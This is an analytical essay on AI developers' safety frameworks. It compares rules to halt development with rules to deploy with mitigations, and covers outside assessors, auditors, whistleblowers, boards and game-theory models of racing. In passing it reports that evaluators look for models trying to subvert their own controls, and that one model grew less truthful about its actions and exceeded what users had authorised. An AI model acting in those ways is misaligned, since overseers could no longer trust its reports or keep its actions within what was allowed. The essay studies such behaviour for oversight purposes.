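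OpenAI's pilot, which began in November, is more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, during both training and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

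Both projects check mitigations, or the evidence for them, which is useful because outsiders have the most trouble seeing these. Neither team has announced that it will check whether OpenAI follows its framework. People on site might well notice if a training run continued during a supposed halt, but only if they were there at the time. If the pilots started when they were announced, Transluce's would end around the new year and Apollo's in March.

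Altman had pledged in September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilot programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. The assessors are supposed to help with this same problem of developers falling short of their promises. In this case, the pledge was specific enough for people to see that OpenAI had not yet kept it.

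Delaying publication of assessors' findings suits a promise to mitigate better than a promise to stop. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish. This is sensible for a security flaw, because publishing it at once would help attackers, but it would be a poor rule for a broken promise to halt training, which the public needs to hear about while the training is still going on. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so it can at least warn readers if it could not see something important.

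### Auditors who arrive before the standard

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made a set of voluntary commitments in September called the White House Accord. Under the accord, they are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before they know exactly what standards to audit against.

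An auditor can check both kinds of promise. Checking a stop is fairly simple, since the auditor only has to compare the date of the order with records of what the computers were doing. For a mitigation, the auditor can confirm that staff ran the promised tests and reported the results honestly. But if a framework requires only that safeguards be sufficient, the auditor has no fixed standard to compare the results with, and may end up certifying only that the company followed its procedure.

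It also matters who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit, and the factories began to pollute less. The companies under the Accord are hiring their own auditors, as the factories used to. Auditors also have more room to favour a client when judging an AI safeguard than when measuring smoke.

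Anthropic already has a third party review its main procedural commitments every year. Legislators have been slower to require audits. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, to give the new auditing profession time to grow, but the enacted law does not. A bill in the New York State Senate would add a yearly check on whether companies had complied with their frameworks.

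### Employees and boards

Employees are probably the best check on a halt in training, since some of them would know if the company broke it. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling the attorney general or a federal authority that the company has broken the law, and a company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. If a dismissed employee shows that reporting contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report.

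These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who sees a forbidden run may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Davis Polk points out that New York's act has no whistleblower protections. The protections also help less with the promise to deploy with mitigations, since an employee who thinks a safeguard is too weak often has only a professional disagreement to report. Written pass marks make it easier for staff to speak up, because they can then report that a colleague ignored a failed test.

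A board can check either kind of promise, and can act before the promise is broken. Under OpenAI's governance framework, important changes go to a safety committee of the board "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring the committee's consent. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised to get its board's approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. This would add little burden, and it would put named people on record as having accepted the risk.

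Directors might not refuse, however. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, then took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. That dispute was not about a capability threshold, but a board that ordered a long halt would face the same threat from employees and investors whose shares' value depended on the next model. Its formal power to stop the company would therefore be much more effective if a regulator or a court also insisted on the halt.

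## What each rule does to competition between developers

Employees and investors would resist a long halt largely because they expect rivals to overtake any company that stops. Mitigations also cost money that a rival might save, but they usually cost less than a halt, and the company that pays for them gets some of the benefit. Two simple games show why these differences could affect what companies choose to do.

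### Two companies, two precautions

Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and each must decide whether to take a precaution without knowing what the other will do. In one game the precaution is halting development, and in the other it is a set of mitigations. The numbers are invented and show how well each developer does overall, including its own losses if there is a catastrophe, with the first developer's result listed first.

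| Who takes the precaution | Halting | Mitigating |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Only the first company | 0 and 4 | 2 and 2.5 |
| Neither company | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

A company gets 4 by continuing and 3 by halting if its rival halts, and 1 by continuing and 0 by halting if its rival continues. Each company therefore continues whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 1, though they would each get 3 if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the AI companies' situation in July 2026.

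A company that mitigates gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2.5 if its rival also mitigates, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival does nothing. Each company therefore mitigates without needing a promise from the other.

The games differ in who benefits from a precaution. Halting lowers a company's own payoff by 1 and raises its rival's by 3, whatever the rival does. The mitigation payoffs are consistent with a case in which one company's mitigations add 1.5 to each company's payoff, the other's add another 1 to each, and each company loses 0.5 by carrying out its own. The outcome changes as that loss grows.

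| Cost to each company | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both mitigate |
| Between 1 and 1.5 | One mitigates and the other relies on it |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | Neither mitigates, though both would gain if both did |
| Above 2.5 | Neither mitigates, and neither would gain if both did |

Once the cost passes 1.5, the companies face the same dilemma as with halting. Even when mitigations cost less, a company may not adopt them if it gets too little of the benefit. If the cost stays at 0.5 but each company counts only 40 per cent of the benefit, one company would mitigate and the other would rely on it. If each counted less than a third, neither would mitigate.

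Competition should therefore produce some mitigations more readily than others. A company can charge customers for a model that no longer deletes their files, but stopping Larch, the imaginary biology model, from helping with pathogens mostly protects people who aren't its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Competition generally leads those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the supplier may invest too little because it gets only part of the value it creates.

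Some current mitigations seem to affect customers little. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, found that Anthropic's Fable 5 handed 2 per cent of the tasks in one test to an older model. Anthropic says this happens in under 5 per cent of sessions. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026) reports that when Anthropic added stronger cyber safeguards to a cheaper model, Sonnet 5.5, in September, it left the price unchanged and said the model ran at least 30 per cent faster than the previous one. These figures leave out the staff and computing power behind the safeguards, which can be expensive, as OpenAI's monitoring shows.

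Experience also gives the halting game some support. Felstead recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. However, the labs may have thought their models were not dangerous enough to justify a pause, in which case they did not face a dilemma.

### How racing wears down mitigations

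Mitigations can take time as well as money, and time matters more in a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's enmity, e, is 0 if it doesn't mind who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

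Suppose that none of the n teams knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, which gives s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

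With μ and e both at 1, two teams would choose a safety level of a half, giving a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Five teams would choose a fifth, giving an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the enmity (e) between the two teams fell to a half, they would choose complete safety.

The teams in this model never halt, and they compete by cutting their mitigations, so racing can undermine a mitigation rule whenever mitigations slow a company down. The mitigation game above leaves this out by keeping the cost of mitigation fixed, but in a close race a company could lose its lead by spending an extra month on testing.

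The model also suggests a danger in halting alone. If the teams know each other's skills, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead would choose a safety level of 0.6, but only 0.2 if it halted until its lead shrank to 0.2 and then resumed racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and that players also responded to their opponents' latest moves. People playing a simple game are a rough guide to companies, but a developer that halts and loses its lead could well become less careful afterwards.

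### When halting can pay

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask what would make rivals cooperate. One factor is trust. If p is the chance that the rival will also halt, a company that follows its own interests will halt when

3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) > 4 × p + 1 × (1 − p).

The left side is 3p and the right side is 3p + 1, so in the halting game no amount of trust is enough to make a company halt. The payoffs have to change first. Suppose the company that continues alone gets 2.5 instead of 4. A company would then halt if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to halt too. Askell and colleagues' other factors all concern payoffs, such as a smaller gain from exploiting a rival's restraint or a smaller loss from being exploited.

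Pharmaceutical companies also gain from being first, yet they don't generally race to sell unsafe drugs. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the company that sells them. These pressures are weaker in AI, because customers can rarely judge how safe a model is and much of the harm falls on other people. Askell and colleagues also point out that being first is not always an advantage, since later companies can learn from the first one's research and mistakes. If that holds for AI, the 4 in the halting game is too high.

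Repetition can also make halting more attractive. Suppose the companies play the halting game repeatedly, and each never halts again once the other breaks a halt. Halting is then in their interest if each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. If a breach stays secret for two rounds, that minimum rises to about 58 per cent. But Askell and colleagues warn that very fast progress could make the race more like a single round, since a company that gets far enough ahead no longer has to fear retaliation.

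Danger to the companies themselves can also make a halt worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the more advanced firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Two equally advanced firms, level with safety, prefer keeping pace with it to racing if

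risk of disaster ≥ (1 − g) × growth in profits from racing,

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits at a rate of 40 per cent a year and safety moves at half their top speed. Keeping pace would then give up growth of 20 per cent a year, so it would be worthwhile if racing carried a yearly risk at a rate of at least 20 per cent.

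In this model, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and restraint is the only stable outcome when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be stable, so the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do. The results apply best to an AI model that escapes control and wrecks the economy its developer depends on. They apply less well to Larch, because a company could survive an epidemic that its AI model had helped someone cause.

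Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues earlier found that knowing more about rivals' abilities makes a race more dangerous. The two results are compatible because, in the earlier model, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to what the others do. A company may cut corners on safety if it learns of a rival's lead, but it can also stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. Outside assessors could report that a company has stopped without revealing much about its lead.

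*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not always the best choice, because people may overestimate the rewards of winning and because racing makes opponents more likely to race. This is a good reason to doubt the exact numbers in the halting game, but a company would have to believe the paper's reasoning before it stopped.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives rough estimates of how much the risk of catastrophe falls when one lab holds back alone and when a rule binds every lab. In the paper's scenario, three labs race through a period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing the best human scientists. Each lab spends half its computing power on making models more capable and 5 per cent on safety, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one lab almost stops capability research, the others reduce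 the share of computing power they spend on it from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. A rule that held all three labs to the same limit would reduce the risk to 6 per cent. The lone lab therefore achieves about 27 per cent of the risk reduction that a joint rule would.

If all three labs instead raise their spending on safety to 25 per cent, the risk falls to 54 per cent. It would fall further, but the labs respond by racing faster and raise their spending on capability research to 75 per cent. When Gan instead makes safety research more productive, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. A mitigation rule can therefore encourage racing by making it less dangerous.

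Many of these results depend on a starting risk of 75 per cent, which comes from one group's scenario, so the figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Still, if one company halting alone cut the risk by 18 percentage points, the halt would be useful even if that company lost a great deal.

### Companies copy reports more readily than halts

If the game-theory models are roughly right, we should expect companies to adopt each other's easy precautions and be slower to adopt burdensome ones. The wording of their frameworks gives some evidence of this. OpenAI based its risk criteria partly on Meta's, and it acknowledges in its 2025 framework that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy.

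Meta's 2026 framework closely resembles OpenAI's. OpenAI had promised to explain "how we'll confirm internally and show externally" that its safeguards are sufficient, and Meta promises to explain "how we'll confirm internally and demonstrate externally" that its own are. Both frameworks also have a separate category for risks that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. Meta seems unlikely to have drafted its text independently, though the similarity doesn't prove copying.

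Some of this borrowing probably raised standards. Meta now promises to publish a report with each frontier model it releases, including test results, mitigations and the reasons for releasing it. It also promises to disclose known problems with its tests, such as signs that training has taught a model to obscure its reasoning. A company that publishes this much lets critics check its claims and makes rivals that publish less look secretive.

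The shared criteria had a more mixed effect. They gave companies a common way to choose which risks to cover, but if one company's definition excludes a danger, several companies can drop it from their frameworks at once. OpenAI dropped persuasion when it adopted the criteria, though partly for other reasons.

Rules to halt development have spread less well among developers than reporting has. Anthropic and Meta both moved away from their stop rules in early 2026, and Meta seems to have borrowed OpenAI's language about safeguards without its instruction to "halt further development". The companies appear to be converging on a weaker response, at least in what they say they will normally do.

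However, OpenAI kept its halt clause after both changes and Meta kept a conditional stop, so this is not a simple race to the bottom. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so legal pressure may also explain why reports spread. With only three companies to compare, it is hard to tell whether they imitated each other, responded to the law, or independently solved the same problem in the same way.

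### What the 2026 pauses cost in rank

Companies fear that they will lose their place at the frontier if they stop, and the pauses of 2026 give a first chance to see whether they do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of 169 and 174 below come from its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, of 11 November 2026. On 17 November, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

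| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | 161 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 174 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | By 17 November | About 174 |

OpenAI paused some of its work in August and released GPT-6.2 Astra, the highest-scoring model on one index, in September. It paused again that month, lost first place 67 days after Astra's release, and roughly drew level about a week later. Astra came second on another index, from Artificial Analysis. There is no sign in these rankings that the pauses pushed OpenAI out of the leading group.

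An effect of the expected size would be almost impossible to detect. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, two weeks of progress adds about half a point and six weeks adds about 1.6 points. But Epoch AI estimates that Fable 5's true score is between 158 and 169, a range equal to more than nine months of progress. Ordinary progress over the 67 days between Astra and Fable 5.2 would also account for about half of the 5-point gap between them.

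Progress has recently been faster than that trend. Anthropic gained 13 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, or about 31 points a year. At that rate, six weeks of progress comes to about 3.6 points, more than twice as much as on the earlier trend. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, a pause of the same length will set a company back further each year, as the models become more dangerous.

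The main problem is that nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would have released, and when, without the pauses, and better measurements would not solve this. Anthropic, its closest rival, was also holding back, so OpenAI was not really pausing while its main competitor surged ahead. In late August, 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), which summarises a TIME cover story, observed that neither company had released a new frontier model for nearly two months.

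OpenAI also had other problems. Sam Altman told TIME that the company was behind where it had wanted to be on products and pre-training. Its annualised revenue was about $40 billion, compared with more than $65 billion for Anthropic. These problems had been building before the August pause, so the pause does not explain OpenAI's weaker position.

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. 吕 reports that the model had become less truthful about its actions and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the cancellation. OpenAI probably lost more customers that autumn from cancelling the release than from the eleven-day training pause, though no capability threshold seems to have required the cancellation.

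Even GPT-6.2 Astra's score is hard to interpret. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) finds that the model writes and reasons much less per task than its competitors, and suggests that OpenAI tuned it to save money. The model might have scored higher if OpenAI had let it reason for longer, regardless of what happened to its training in August.

The index also covers only publicly available models. OpenAI's largest delayed training run was for future versions of Astra, so part of the slowdown may appear in the index in 2027. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company moved resources towards safety during the August pause. That could have slowed capability research even after training resumed, or prevented accidents that would have slowed it more.

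The rankings are evidence against the claim that a company at the frontier cannot stop for even a few weeks. They provide very little evidence about a year-long halt, which would put a company 14 points behind at the older rate of progress and 31 at the recent one. An outside assessor could learn more by comparing OpenAI's internal schedules before each pause with what happened afterwards, and by asking which customers left and why.

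### Who gains from each rule

A stop rule can intensify competition below a threshold. A company has a reason to get as close to the threshold as it can, because everything short of it is allowed and its rivals may stop there too. Even in the cooperative outcome of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms race whenever they are below the safety line. Several developers could end up just under the threshold, where a small testing error would matter most. But a developer could stay below it by removing a dangerous ability, for example by leaving the relevant knowledge out of Larch's training data. That would be a good result, provided the tests could distinguish a missing ability from a hidden one.

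Competition gives developers another reason not to test. If two companies have similar models and only one tests its model thoroughly, that company may be the only one that has to halt. In the halting game, it would get 0 and its rival would get 4. Magic's rule stops development until proper tests are ready, so it doesn't reward a developer for not knowing what its model can do, but it would help more if every developer had the same rule. Under a mitigation rule, the company that tests risks only the cost of extra safeguards.

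Mitigation rules can favour large companies, because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. If adequate security, classifiers and expert testing cost $400 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of OpenAI's revenue and about 0.6 per cent of Anthropic's, but 40 per cent for a developer with revenue of $1 billion. Monitoring costs grow with use, so they are less of a barrier. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) suggests that labs could share computing power for safety work, which would support smaller developers.

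Subsidies are another option, though they could have unexpected effects. In the model from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidising the less careful developer is often better, because the more careful one will not give up as much safety to keep up. A government would find that hard to defend, since it would be rewarding the company it was worried about.

Losing small developers could have some safety benefits. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing labs and 75 per cent with three, and Armstrong and colleagues also find that fewer teams usually means less danger. But the remaining companies could charge more and would have more influence over the rules. A stop rule could also help incumbents that already sold profitable models, by keeping newcomers from catching up.

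Restricted access gives some customers an advantage over others. When Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, those organisations could look for flaws in their software before others had the same tool. A bank outside the group might have to wait while its competitors became more secure. The developer chooses who gets access, so it could favour its largest customers or its own investors. Meta's idea of giving access first to major software providers and open-source projects is easier to defend, because repairs to their software protect many people who never get access.

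A developer usually has better access to its own model than any customer does. A company that withholds a model gives up sales, but it can still use the model to write code and run experiments for the next one. It may fall less far behind than people would expect from the lost sales, while rivals and the public see only an older product. A rule meant to slow the race therefore has to limit the developer's own use of the model as well as its release.
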